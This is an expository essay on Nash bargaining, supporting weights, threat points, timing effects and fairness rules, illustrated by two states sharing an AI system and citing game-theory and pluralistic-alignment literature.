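At (8, 6), with equal exponents and a disagreement point of (3.5, 0), the weights are 1/4.5 for Large and 1/6 for Small, a ratio of 4:3. Large has the higher weight because it gains less from the deal. Matveenko proves in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* that, with equal exponents, raising one party's gain by a small percentage lowers the other's by the same percentage. One percent of Large's gain is 0.045 and one percent of Small's is 0.06, so at this point one unit for Large trades against 4/3 units for Small, which matches the ratio of their weights.

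An example from Nash's paper shows how the formula works at a corner. Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the formula gives Bill a weight of 5 and Jack a weight of 12. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing the unweighted sum of utilities would leave it with Bill. With the weights, it counts for 10 if Bill keeps it and 12 if Jack gets it, so it goes to Jack. The same trade maximizes the weighted sum whenever Jack's weight is two to three times Bill's, and the formula gives a ratio of 2.4.

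### Converting weights into exponents

Rearranging the formula gives each party's exponent, which is proportional to its weight multiplied by its gain, *wᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*). If the exponents add up to 1, each is the party's share of the total weighted gain. At (8, 6), with weights of 4:3 and a disagreement point of (3.5, 0), the weighted gains are 4 × 4.5 = 18 and 3 × 6 = 18, so the exponents are equal.

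If the disagreement point is (0, 0), however, the weighted gains are 32 and 18, and the exponents are 0.64 and 0.36. The outcome and the weights are the same as before, so someone who sees only the weights can't tell the two cases apart. In the first case, Large and Small bargain equally well and Large has a better alternative. In the second, neither has an alternative and Large is the stronger bargainer.

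We can find the exponents on a graph with a ruler. The supporting line at (8, 6) is 4*x* + 3*y* = 50. The horizontal and vertical lines through the disagreement point (3.5, 0) meet the supporting line at (12.5, 0) and (3.5, 12). The point (8, 6) is halfway between these intersections, so the exponents are equal. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) instead, the intersections are at (12.5, 0) and about (0, 16.67), and (8, 6) is 64 percent of the way toward Large's end. Matveenko proves the general version, with a plane in place of the line when there are three parties.

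At a corner, the inverse gives a range of answers. Jack's weight can be between two and three times Bill's, so Bill's exponent can be between about 0.44 and 0.55. A modest change in bargaining skill within that range would leave their trade unchanged.

### How an outside option changes the weights

Suppose Large and Small have equal exponents, and Large's alternative to a deal improves while Small's stays at zero. The formulas give these results for the two feasible sets:

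| Disagreement point | Outcome in the quarter-disc | Weights | Outcome in the triangle | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (7.07, 7.07) | 1:1 | (6, 3) | 1:2 |
| (3.5, 0) | (8, 6) | 4:3 | (7.75, 2.125) | 1:2 |
| (6, 0) | (8.73, 4.88) | 1.79:1 | (9, 1.5) | 1:2 |

In the quarter-disc, Large's better outside option raises its weight relative to Small's, because it reduces Large's gain from the deal more than Small's. As the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (3.5, 0), Large's gain falls from 7.07 to 4.5, while Small's falls from 7.07 to 6.

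The same change in the triangle halves Small's utility between the first row and the last, but the weights stay at 1:2. Both gains shrink in the same proportion, so their ratio can't change. Unequal exponents don't change the weights either. With exponents of 0.9 and 0.1 and no outside options, the outcome is (10.8, 0.6) and the weights are still 1:2. Any bargain strictly between the ends of the sloping edge has these weights, because the slope of the edge determines them, while power determines where on the edge the bargain falls. An inspector who compared the system's weights before and after Large improved its alternative would find no change.

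With more than two parties, another reason not to equate outside options with weights is that a group may have an alternative that none of its members has alone. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) subtracts each individual's disagreement utility before multiplying, as Nash did, but treats a group's alternative as a constraint on the agreement. If the agreement already gives the group more than it could get by leaving together, slightly improving the group's alternative changes neither the outcome nor the weights.

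### Where a utilitarian and an egalitarian agree

The supporting weights also equalize the two parties' gains at (8, 6) when each gain is multiplied by its weight. Large's gain of 4.5 times 4 and Small's gain of 6 times 3 are both 18. On this scale, a utilitarian, who wants the largest total, and an egalitarian, who wants the worse-off party to have as much as possible, both choose (8, 6).

In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley accepts an outcome only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both efficient, meaning it has the largest total scaled utility, and equitable. For a bargaining problem, this requirement leads to the Nash solution. Matveenko recounts that Menahem Yaari (1981) called the two criteria utilitarian and egalitarian.

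In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) reaches the same result from behind a veil of ignorance, where you don't know which person you will be. A utilitarian maximizes average expected utility, which requires a probability of being each person and a scale for each person's utility. An egalitarian maximizes the lowest expected utility, which requires a zero point and a scale for each person. Garrabrant takes the probabilities and zero points as given but sees no independent way to choose the scales. If they are chosen badly, a utilitarian can end up giving nearly all the resources to someone whose utilities are enormous, and an egalitarian can end up giving them to someone whose utility can hardly rise above zero.

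Garrabrant proves that some choice of scales makes the two rules agree if everyone can get positive utility at once and lotteries are available. For any initial scales, some policy maximizes the average logarithm of people's expected utilities, weighted by the probability of being each person. This policy is an unequal Nash solution with those probabilities as exponents. Changing a person's scale only adds a constant to this average, so the same policy remains best, and we can choose scales on which it gives everyone an expected utility of exactly 1.

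Suppose another policy gave a higher average, 1 + *ε*. Mixing in a small chance *p* of that policy would raise the average utility by *pε*. Near 1, the logarithm of a number rises as fast as the number itself, so the average logarithm would also rise by about *pε*. But the average logarithm was already at its maximum, so no such policy exists, and giving everyone 1 is optimal for the utilitarian. It is also optimal for the egalitarian, because if everyone could have at least 1 and somebody more, the average would exceed 1.

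The post originally claimed more about uniqueness than it proved. Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in the comments that the proof showed that the Nash solution has this property, but not that other outcomes lack it. Garrabrant agreed, corrected the post and gave a counterexample with three people. Person A can have any utility up to 1, and B and C can have any pair with *b*² + *c*² ≤ 1. If A's scale is small enough, A is always the worst off, so the egalitarian rule only requires that A get the maximum. B and C can then split their share in many ways, such as (0.8, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.8), and for each split there are scales under which it also maximizes the utilitarian sum.

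Uniqueness returns if everyone must also end up with the same rescaled utility. If we choose units in which this utility is 1, the average logarithm of utility is 0. For any other feasible policy, the average logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average utility, because the logarithm curve bends downward. That average is at most 1, because the original policy maximizes average rescaled utility, so the logarithm of the average is at most 0. The original policy therefore maximizes the average logarithm, which makes it the Nash solution. The problem in the counterexample can't arise with two people.

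Matveenko's version of the theorem allows for unequal bargaining power. The egalitarian's scale for each party is one divided by that party's gain, and the utilitarian's weight is that scale multiplied by the party's exponent. In Garrabrant's version, the probability of being each person takes the place of the exponent. So an exponent of 0.9 could mean that Large is a much tougher negotiator or that it has nine tenths of the people. The formula is the same in both cases, but only population looks like a moral reason for the weight.

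The scales in this result depend on the feasible set and the disagreement point, so a utilitarian who fixed the scales beforehand might disagree with the egalitarian. If one unit counts the same for each state and the disagreement point is (3.5, 0), maximizing the sum of the gains gives (7.07, 7.07), while equalizing the gains gives about (8.60, 5.10). The egalitarian rule is worse for Small here because it equalizes gains over the disagreement point and so keeps Large's initial advantage. Rachmilevitch (2023) explains in *The Nash bargaining solution* that with two parties the Nash solution always lies between these two points, as (8, 6) does.

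With three parties this can fail. In Rachmilevitch's counterexample, they divide a pie, and their utilities are essentially proportional to their slices. Suppose the whole pie is worth 10 to the first party, 6 to the second and 0.6 to the third. A utilitarian gives it all to the first. An egalitarian gives each party a utility of about 0.52, and most of the pie goes to the third because it gets so little utility from each slice. The Nash solution gives each a third of the pie, so the second party gets a utility of 2, more than under either of the other rules.

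Calling a bargaining rule utilitarian can also mislead. Anthony DiGiovanni objected in a comment on Garrabrant's post that utilitarians usually care about people's welfare rather than the satisfaction of everyone's goals. Suppose nearly all agents are machines without feelings whose only goal is to make paperclips. If they have as much power as everyone else, a bargain should produce a lot of paperclips. But on many moral views, nobody would have a reason to make paperclips for them if they were locked in a box.

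### When the disagreement point comes from threats

So far the disagreement point has been fixed. In practice, parties can prepare for a breakdown in talks, and in 1963 Harsanyi proposed a general solution that takes this into account. Suppose Small has a modest AI system of its own, so that the disagreement point in the quarter-disc is (3.5, 2). With equal exponents, the Nash solution is about (7.52, 6.59), with weights of 1.14:1. Now suppose Large could jam Small's system if the talks failed, but would lose 0.5 units of utility by doing so. This moves the disagreement point to (3, 0). The solution becomes about (7.86, 6.18), with weights of 1.27:1, so Large gains utility and weight without carrying out the threat.

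In Harsanyi's solution for two parties, each party chooses the threat that maximizes its own weighted disagreement utility minus the other's. They then agree on a Pareto-optimal outcome that gives them equal weighted gains and is supported by the same weights. This is the conversion formula with equal exponents, except that the threats and the weights now have to be consistent with each other. Jamming works for Large because it hurts Small far more than it hurts Large, even after weighting. A threat that did equal weighted harm to both would not help Large.

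With three or more parties, every possible coalition plans for a conflict with everyone outside it. The same weights apply to all these conflicts, and within each coalition the members' weighted gains over their fallback positions are equal. Harsanyi proved that such a solution exists under certain conditions, though there may be several.

Adopting these weights as a standard of fairness would reward whoever could make the most damaging threats. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies bargains between agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate, and asks what should count as disagreement there. Treutlein shows that bargaining from a threat point can lead to outcomes worse than a Nash equilibrium, in which each party makes its best response to what the others do.

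### Armstrong's rule for very unequal parties

An appendix to Treutlein's paper discusses a rule that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2013 with parties of very unequal power in mind. Armstrong imagined a galactic republic meeting a slug that owns at most one leaf. If we set each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1 and then add the utilities, a sizeable part of the galaxy's output goes to the slug. Armstrong thought no powerful party would accept such terms.

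Armstrong's rule rescales each party's utility so that 0 is the disagreement outcome and 1 is what the party would get if it controlled all the other's decisions. The parties then maximize the sum of the rescaled utilities, so each party's weight is one divided by the largest gain it could make. The republic gets a huge weight because control over the slug would bring it only one leaf, while the slug gets a tiny weight because control over the republic would bring it a galaxy of leaves. In the Nash solution with equal exponents, each party's weight is instead one divided by the gain it actually makes.

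This difference matters most on a flat edge. In the triangle with a disagreement point of (0.1, 0), the largest possible gains are 11.9 for Large and 6 for Small, and the rule gives everything to Large. If the disagreement point is (0, 0.1) instead, the rule gives everything to Small, while the Nash solution barely changes.

The rule can even make a party worse off than if it had refused to deal. With a disagreement point of (3.5, 2), Large could gain at most 8.5 and Small at most 4, so the weights are about 1:2.1. The rule then selects (0, 6), which leaves Large with nothing when it would have had 3.5 without a deal. Armstrong accepted such losses, arguing that a party that doesn't know whom it will meet is about as likely to win as to lose, and does better on average by maximizing the sum. A party that expects to be weak in nearly every negotiation has little reason to accept that argument.

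Treutlein objects more generally to choosing a compromise by adding rescaled utilities, because the result can leave a party worse off than no compromise would. Treutlein prefers to start from a bargaining solution. Armstrong also considered excluding deals that make anyone worse off. Excluding them in this example would move the outcome to (3.5, 4.25), where Large gains nothing by signing. The Nash solution is (5.75, 3.125), which gives each state half the most it could gain without making the other worse off.

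## One choice or many: where bargaining and fixed weights part

In the quarter-disc, three different rules would give Large and Small about (7.07, 7.07). The first maximizes the sum of the two states' utilities, weighted 1:1. The second is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The third is an unequal Nash solution with a disagreement point of (3.5, 0) and exponents of about 0.34 for Large and 0.66 for Small. The conversion formula gives these exponents for weights of 1:1 at this point. An inspector who saw only this decision could not tell which rule the shared system followed.

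The rules give different results on a different feasible set. The table adds the triangle and its mirror image, 2*x* + *y* ≤ 12. The mirror image could describe a computing job that suits Small's project better than Large's.

| Rule | Quarter-disc | *x* + 2*y* ≤ 12 | 2*x* + *y* ≤ 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 1:1 | (7.07, 7.07) | (12, 0) | (0, 12) |
| Nash solution from (0, 0) | (7.07, 7.07) | (6, 3) | (3, 6) |
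| Unequal Nash solution from (3.5, 0) | (7.07, 7.07) | (6.35, 2.82) | (4.34, 3.32) |

For both Nash solutions, the supporting weights are 1:1 in the quarter-disc, 1:2 in the triangle and 2:1 in its mirror image. Each bargaining outcome maximises some weighted sum, but the weights change from case to case, so no fixed-weight rule can match either solution. Small might look at the quarter-disc, conclude that weights of 1:1 are as good for it as Nash bargaining, sign a treaty with those weights, and then get nothing in the triangle.

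### A coin toss between two decisions

Suppose the states don't yet know which job will come up. A fair coin decides between the triangle and its mirror image, and without a deal both states get 0. If they wait for the toss and then bargain, the Nash solution is (6, 3) or (3, 6), so each state can expect 4.5. With fixed weights of 1:1, the whole job goes to the state it suits, which gets 12 while the other gets 0, so each can expect 6.

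Fixed weights make both states a third better off ex ante, before the coin lands, but leave one of them with nothing ex post, after it lands.

The loss comes from the timing of the bargain, because a single Nash bargain struck before the toss also gives each state 6. The states then choose one plan covering both results, and each state's expected utility is the average of what it gets after heads and after tails. The possible pairs of expected utilities fill the region where 2*x* + *y* ≤ 18 and *x* + 2*y* ≤ 18, which has outer corners at (9, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 9). The product of the gains is highest at (6, 6), which the states can reach only by giving each job entirely to the state it suits.

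The states could soften this plan by guaranteeing some utility to the loser of the toss. Each unit guaranteed takes two from the winner, which lowers each state's expected utility by half a unit. A guarantee of 3 brings it back to 4.5.

Somebody also has to enforce the plan, because a state that loses the toss gets 0 and would get 3 if it could reopen the talks. If Large had an outside option worth 3.5, it would walk out after losing.

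### Armstrong's argument for fixing the weights

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the rule for very unequal parties, also made a general argument for fixing the weights in advance. In his example, two players can divide four euros as 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1, but one of them can instead take an aircraft carrier and leave the other with nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a bargaining rule that gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, gives that player a 50% chance of the carrier and the other player a 50% chance of three euros. If the players don't yet know who will have the carrier option, each can expect a quarter of a carrier and a small amount of money. If they agree in advance that whoever has the option will use it, each can expect half a carrier.

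If the states maximize *x* + *μy* in every decision that might come up, with the same positive *μ* each time, no other plan can be better for both. A plan that was better for both would have a higher expected weighted sum. But a plan's expected weighted sum is the average of its weighted sums in the separate decisions, weighted by their probabilities, and the states have already made each of those as large as possible.

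Suppose a plan is Pareto-optimal before the states know which decision they face. Because the set of expected utilities is convex, there are weights for which the plan maximizes the weighted sum of the states' expected utilities. The plan must then maximize the sum with those same weights in every possible decision. If it failed to in one of them, switching to a better point there would raise the overall weighted sum, which is already at its maximum.

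On a flat edge the weights leave a tie, which the states need some way to break. The result also covers a series of decisions, but only if the utility from one doesn't depend on the results of the others. It would fail if the parties divided a left shoe today and the matching right shoe tomorrow. The result also requires the parties to agree on the probabilities, since parties with different beliefs can gain by betting with each other.

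More important for Small, the argument doesn't show that both states gain from any particular weights. Suppose nine jobs in ten suit Large. Bargaining after each draw gives average utilities of (5.7, 3.3), while fixed weights of 1:1 give (10.8, 1.2), which leaves Small with almost two thirds less. A single Nash bargain in advance gives (6.6, 3.3). Under that plan, Small gets every job that suits it and about 39 percent of each of the others, and the supporting weights are 1:2. Bargaining after each draw is still wasteful here, but weights of 1:1 remove the waste at Small's expense.

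Armstrong recognized that the parties would have to bargain over *μ*, with each trying to reduce the other's weight. They could use the Nash solution for this one negotiation, or base *μ* on how much each values a common currency.

A critic replied that every bargaining solution already amounts to a choice of *μ* for the decision at hand. The critic took Armstrong's real claim to be about dynamic consistency, meaning that the parties should choose *μ* before the coin lands and keep it afterwards. The critic questioned this because it lets the parties use new information to adjust their tactics but not their idea of fairness. If fairness exists to help agents with different aims cooperate, the critic argued, new information might be a good reason to strike a new bargain. Otherwise a party may end up with no reason to cooperate except a promise it made when it knew less. Armstrong answered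 that dynamic consistency followed from requiring Pareto optimality in advance and was not an assumption of the argument.

The critic was right that a single bargain can't violate Armstrong's condition, since any Pareto-optimal point has supporting weights. Armstrong's proof shows that changing the weights between decisions can reduce expected utility. But that loss is measured before the toss, and a state that has already lost the toss would not recover any of it by keeping to the old weights.

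### Myerson's theorems on timing

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, treated timing as a property of whole rules. The paper's two theorems concern rules that choose a point from every convex, comprehensive feasible set. A set is comprehensive if the parties can always throw utility away.

The first theorem uses a linearity condition. If chance will decide between two feasible sets, the rule must give the parties the same expected utilities whether they apply it to plans beforehand or to the actual set afterwards. Myerson proves that a Pareto-optimal rule with this property must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. Fixed weights of 1:1 satisfy this condition in the coin example, because they give each state an expected 6 either way. Linearity doesn't require equal weights,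 however.

The second theorem weakens linearity to concavity, which requires only that no party expect less from applying the rule early than from applying it late. If the rule is also Pareto-optimal and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule keeps the parties' utilities in a fixed proportion, such as one to one. In the coin example, the one-to-one rule gives (4, 4) in either triangle if applied after the toss and (6, 6) if applied before it, so both states would want to apply it early.

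The Nash solution is Pareto-optimal and satisfies the independence axiom, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian. By the second theorem it must violate concavity, so Nash bargaining before uncertainty is resolved must sometimes leave a party worse off than bargaining afterward. Suppose a fair coin decides between the triangle and a decision without conflict, in which Large can have up to 2 and Small up to 5, whatever the other gets. If the states bargain after the toss, they agree on (6, 3) in the triangle or (2, 5) in the other decision, so each has an expected utility of 4. If they strike a single Nash bargain before the toss, they agree on (10, 1) in the triangle and (2, 5) in the other decision, which raises Large's expected utility to 6 and lowers Small's to 3.

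Large gains 2 from the early bargain and Small loses 1, although both plans are Pareto-optimal before the toss. An early Nash bargain depends on what each state will get from the whole plan, so Small's easy gain in one decision reduces what it gets in the other. The early bargain avoided waste in the coin example, but a negotiator for Small should check whether bargaining later would waste anything before agreeing to bargain early.

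A utilitarian rule in Myerson's sense also needs a common unit. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, avoids this requirement by keeping Nash's other three axioms and replacing the independence axiom with a weaker form of linearity. This gives the relative utilitarian solution, which weights each party by one divided by its largest possible gain, as Armstrong's rule for very unequal parties does. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, interprets the linearity condition as dynamic consistency for an arbitrator who must plan before knowing the feasible set.

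In the coin example, each state could gain at most 9 before the toss, so the relative utilitarian solution weights them equally and chooses (6, 6). After the toss, the largest gains are 12 and 6, and every point on the sloping edge ties for the highest weighted sum. The planned outcome is one of these points, even though the weights have changed from 1:1 to 1:2 or 2:1. But because the other points do equally well, the rule alone doesn't commit the states to the plan.

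Pivato gives another argument for the rule in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*. Under certain assumptions, the rule offers each party more expected utility than any other solution that does not depend on the units of utility.

### Diamond's objection

So far the coin has decided which problem the states face, but a coin can also be used to share something. Suppose one of two people will get a prize, and each would value it equally. One policy always gives it to the first person. Another gives it to the first person if a coin lands heads and to the second if it lands tails. With equal weights, the expected sum of utilities is the same under both policies, so a utilitarian is indifferent.

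Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the toss is better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". He therefore rejected one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, that a social ranking must satisfy expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare this with Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one present and two children, and would rather draw lots for it than simply hand it to either child.

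The Nash solution matches the mother's preference, since in the triangle it selects the equivalent of a fair toss for the whole job over either result of the toss. Peitler and Schlag prove that for this reason an arbitrator who always follows the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can't be choosing the best option in a von Neumann–Morgenstern ranking.

Harsanyi defended the utilitarian side in 1975, as Mongin and Pivato recount. One of his replies was that someone who judges for society should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, since Diamond's example tests whether those standards are right.

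Harsanyi's other reply was that a "great lottery of life" has already determined which of the two people is which. If we include that earlier lottery, both had the same chance of being the one who gets the prize, even under the policy that never tosses a coin, so a further toss adds nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues responded in 2010 that lotteries over who one is need not obey the same axioms as lotteries over what one gets. The great lottery is little comfort to Small, whose citizens might accept losing a toss that they watched and still reject the argument that they could have been born in Large.

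Peitler takes Harsanyi's side and tries to explain away the appeal of the coin. People may care about how they are treated, so that losing a public toss is better for them than being passed over. Then a public toss produces better outcomes, and expected utility theory can account for this. To test whether randomization itself has value, we should imagine a secret toss. A coin is also a natural way to break a tie, which a utilitarian can accept. Finally, a coin stops a biased arbitrator from favoring a friend, but Peitler excludes this reason because the theory assumes an unbiased arbitrator.

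The secret toss is a good test, and it weakens the claim that a lottery is fair whatever anyone thinks of it. But it is harder to assume an unbiased arbitrator when Large mostly paid for and built the system, so Small would have a practical reason to insist on a toss it can verify. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's report that it decides clearly for one party in over 94.5 percent of cases as evidence that fairness need not mean splitting the difference. In a legal dispute, though, one side may simply be right, which is not true of two states that both want the same machine.

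Mongin and Pivato show that Diamond's example is a problem for egalitarians too. An observer who cares about equality and treats the two people alike doesn't mind which of them gets the prize. For this observer, the two policies are equally good whether the coin lands heads or tails. Anyone who still prefers the toss must reject the principle that policies with equally good results in every case are equally good. Equality of prospects (ex ante) is therefore different from equality of results (ex post).

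The two ideals can conflict. In another of their examples, a fair coin decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81, for an expected 45 each. In a second gamble, the coin decides who gets 25 and who gets 64, for an expected 44.5 each. Both people prefer the first gamble. An observer who judges results by adding the square roots of the utilities, which gives extra value to gains for the worse off, scores the first gamble at 12 and the second at 13 however the coin lands. This observer therefore prefers the second gamble, against the unanimous preference of the two people. Myerson also noted this possibility in 1981.

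Large and Small face the same choice. Before the toss, both prefer the plan that gives 12 to one and 0 to the other over separate bargains that give 6 and 3. Under the square-root rule, however, the separate bargains score higher, at about 4.18 against 3.46 for the plan. The waste in bargaining separately is therefore a decisive objection only for someone who judges by expected utilities in advance. Someone who judges by the results could accept an average loss of 1.5 units per state to make sure that neither ends up with nothing.

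### Weights that depend on the available options

A fixed-weight rule needs weights from somewhere. Peitler and Schlag ask whether a planner could derive them from preferences alone, without any prior comparison of the parties' utilities, and begin with an impossibility result. No rule can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- The planner's ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
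- The ranking satisfies Strong Pareto.
- The ranking stays the same if the parties swap preferences.
- Only preferences over the options on the current menu matter.
- Removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest.

Peitler and Schlag keep the first three conditions and weaken one of the last two. Both of their solutions depend on whether an option is "comparable" to others, meaning that for each party, some lottery over the others is exactly as good as that option. A comparable option can't be better or worse for anyone than all the others, so it doesn't extend the range of anyone's utility.

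Their first theorem weakens the condition about removing options, so that it covers only comparable ones. This leads to the version of their rule that scales each party's utilities by its worst and best options on the menu. Suppose the menu is (0, 0), (12, 0), (8, 2) and (0, 6). Large's range is twice as wide as Small's, so the weights are 1:2 and the last three options tie. If (12, 0) becomes unavailable, Large's range shrinks to 8 and the weights change to 3:4. Losing its best option has therefore helped Large, because the planner now strictly prefers (8, 2) to (0, 6), although neither option has changed.

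Under the second theorem, the ranking instead stays the same when options disappear, and preferences over unavailable options can affect it. The result is the version that uses all the alternatives possible in the setting. An example that Peitler and Schlag take from David Pearce shows why unavailable options might be relevant. Four of five children prefer a policy that gives them 1,001 toys each to one that gives them 1,000, but the fifth child will die under the first policy and recover under the second. If we also know how each of the four would rank their own death, we can see how little the extra toy matters to them.

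Under this second rule, the weights stay the same across menus as long as preferences and the setting don't change. If the setting includes both the triangle and its mirror image, each state's utility ranges from 0 to 12, so the weights are 1:1 in both. The rule then gives each job to the state it suits, as in the plan that Large and Small would make before the toss. Under the menu-based rule, the weights are 1:2 in one triangle and 2:1 in the other, so all points on each triangle's sloping edge tie.

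Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining, where they think a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve. They recommend the setting-based rule for policymakers, who often make decisions one at a time and need them to be consistent. A shared AI system fits both descriptions, since the states bargain over its terms once and the system then makes many decisions.

The drafters who choose the setting also gain power over the weights. If they count only the triangle as possible, Small's weight is twice Large's. Adding the mirror image, in which Small could get 12 instead of 6, halves Small's relative weight, even if no such job ever comes up. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each application could justify almost any choice.

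## Ways to protect a weak party and their effect on the weights

In the triangle, fixed weights of 1:1 give Large the whole computing job. If Small's negotiators can't rely on the drafters to choose a setting that helps them, they can ask for a higher weight, a guaranteed minimum, or a rule that favors whoever has less. They can also try to change what happens if the talks fail, or count on Large's goodwill.

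### A higher weight or a floor

The simplest protection to request is a higher weight, but this works badly on a flat edge, where the outcome jumps from one corner to the other. In the triangle, the jump comes at a ratio of 1:2, so raising Small's weight from 1 to 1.9 would still leave Small with nothing, while raising it to 2.1 would leave Large with nothing.

A floor requires the system to give Small at least a set amount. If the system maximizes *x* + *y* subject to *y* ≥ 3, the outcome is (6, 3). The floor's shadow price is the amount the sum would fall if the floor rose by one unit. A floor of 4 would give (4, 4) and lower the sum from 9 to 8, so the shadow price is 1. Adding this to Small's original weight of 1 gives an effective weight of 2. The effective weights are therefore 1:2, which are the supporting weights of (6, 3).

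In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for groups that share a limited budget of human feedback for training an AI system. If some way of spending the budget gives every group its minimum, there are positive weights for which at least one of the best ways of spending it also does, though other equally good ways may not. Every point on the triangle's sloping edge ties at 1:2, so a treaty that replaced the floor with those weights would no longer guarantee the minimum.

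Unlike a fixed weight, the effective weight that a floor gives a party depends on the decision. In the quarter-disc, weights of 1:1 already give Small 7.07, so a floor of 3 has no effect and its shadow price is zero. But suppose Small's project took so many resources that Large lost 10 units for each unit Small gained. If the feasible set were *x* + 10*y* ≤ 12, a floor of only 1 would cut Large's utility from 12 to 2 and give Small an effective weight of 10.

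Large might therefore ask for a limit on the utility lost to the floor, or propose that the floor apply to Small's average over many jobs. When a fair coin decides between the triangle and its mirror image and the weights are 1:1, an average floor of 3 lowers neither state's expected utility, while a guarantee of 3 in every job lowers each state's by 1.5.

### Favoring whoever has less

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They apply a concave function to each party's utility before adding, so that each further unit counts for less than the one before. With square roots, the system maximizes √*x* + √*y*. At (8, 2), a little more utility for Small counts twice as much as the same amount for Large. Since Large loses two units for each unit Small gains along the edge, (8, 2) is the best point. Logarithms favor the worse-off party more strongly and give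 (6, 3), which is also the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0). A max-min rule, which makes the smaller utility as large as possible, gives (4, 4).

| What the system maximizes | Outcome in the triangle | Supporting weights |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | (12, 0) | from 1:0 to 1:2 |
| *x* + 3*y* | (0, 6) | from 1:2 to 0:1 |
| *x* + *y*, with a floor of 3 for Small | (6, 3) | 1:2 |
| √*x* + √*y* | (8, 2) | 1:2 |
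| log *x* + log *y* | (6, 3) | 1:2 |
| the smaller of *x* and *y* | (4, 4) | 1:2 |

All bargains between the two corners have the same supporting weights, including those chosen under the last four rules, so an inspector could not tell from the weights which principle was used. Even knowing that the outcome was (6, 3) would not be enough, since either a floor or logarithms could produce it.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a formula that covers all the rules in the table with equal weights and no floor. For two parties, it ranks outcomes by

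((*x*ᵏ + *y*ᵏ)/2)¹ᐟᵏ

where *k* is at most 1. Setting *k* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and 1/2 gives the same ranking as square roots. As *k* approaches 0 the formula approaches the Nash product's ranking, and as *k* falls toward minus infinity it approaches max-min. For any *k* below 1, Large gets 2 to the power 1/(1 − *k*) times as much as Small in the triangle.

A concave function also makes the outcome change smoothly as the weights change. With square roots, raising Small's weight from 1 to 1.5 moves the outcome from (8, 2) to about (5.65, 3.18). But the more strongly a rule favors the worse off, the less the weights matter. With *k* = −5, multiplying Small's weight by ten raises Small's utility only from 3.84 to 4.34. Ding and colleagues prove that in their setting, if a single allocation is best for the worst-off person, any positive weights lead to that allocation once *k* is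 low enough.

We can also reach max-min through weights. Suppose an opponent of both states picks two weights that add up to 1, so as to make the highest possible weighted sum as low as possible. With weights of 1/2 each, the highest sum is 6, at Large's corner. With 1/3 and 2/3, every point on the edge scores 4, and no other weights give a lower maximum. Max-min guarantees each state this same amount. *MPO* (Wang, Gui et al., 2025) uses this equivalence to train language models.

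All of these rules need more than the parties' preferences. If we measure Small's utility in units half the size, so that *y*′ = 2*y*, square roots, logarithms and max-min all select (6, 6), which is (6, 3) in the old units. The differences between them in the table therefore come entirely from the choice of units. Someone who defends (4, 4) as the best outcome for the worst-off state must also defend the claim that 4 units mean the same for both states.

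The outcome that maximizes a sum of logarithms doesn't depend on the units of utility, but it does depend on where zero is set, so a constant that a programmer adds for convenience could hurt the weak party. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every party's reward to keep the values positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. In the triangle, adding 4 to both utilities before taking logarithms moves the outcome from (6, 3) to (8, 2), and adding 12 moves it to (12, 0), which leaves Small with nothing.

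The effect also depends on whether the rule uses expected utilities or results. If the computing job is indivisible, (8, 2) is a lottery in which Large wins the job two times in three. A prioritarian who applies the square root to what each state ends up with scores a win for Large at 3.46 and a win for Small at 2.45, and so gives Large the job for certain. On this job, square roots protect Small only if the system applies them to expected utilities, before the lottery.

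### A baseline without threats

Small can also ask for a different disagreement point. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* starts from a rule called the CoCo value, which resembles Harsanyi's solution with threats but is meant for parties who can pay each other. The rule gives two parties equal shares of the surplus from cooperating, and a party can again gain by threatening damage. If one party acquires an option that is worth nothing to it but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first party can demand $500 for not using the option.

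Diffractor instead requires each party's fallback to be its best response to the other's, judged by what would happen if the talks failed. The parties may coordinate their fallbacks through a shared random signal, which makes the pair a correlated equilibrium. They then split the surplus over the fallback outcome.

If Large threatened to jam Small's system, the disagreement point would move from (3.5, 2) to (3, 0), and the Nash solution in the triangle would move from (5.75, 3.125) to (7.5, 2.25). Jamming is not a best response, because it would leave Large worse off if the talks failed. Diffractor's condition restores the better deal for Small without changing the weights.

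The condition doesn't remove Large's advantage of 3.5, and it excludes only threats that Large would be worse off carrying out. If jamming Small's system freed up electricity that Large could use, jamming would be a best response, and the condition would still allow it as a threat.

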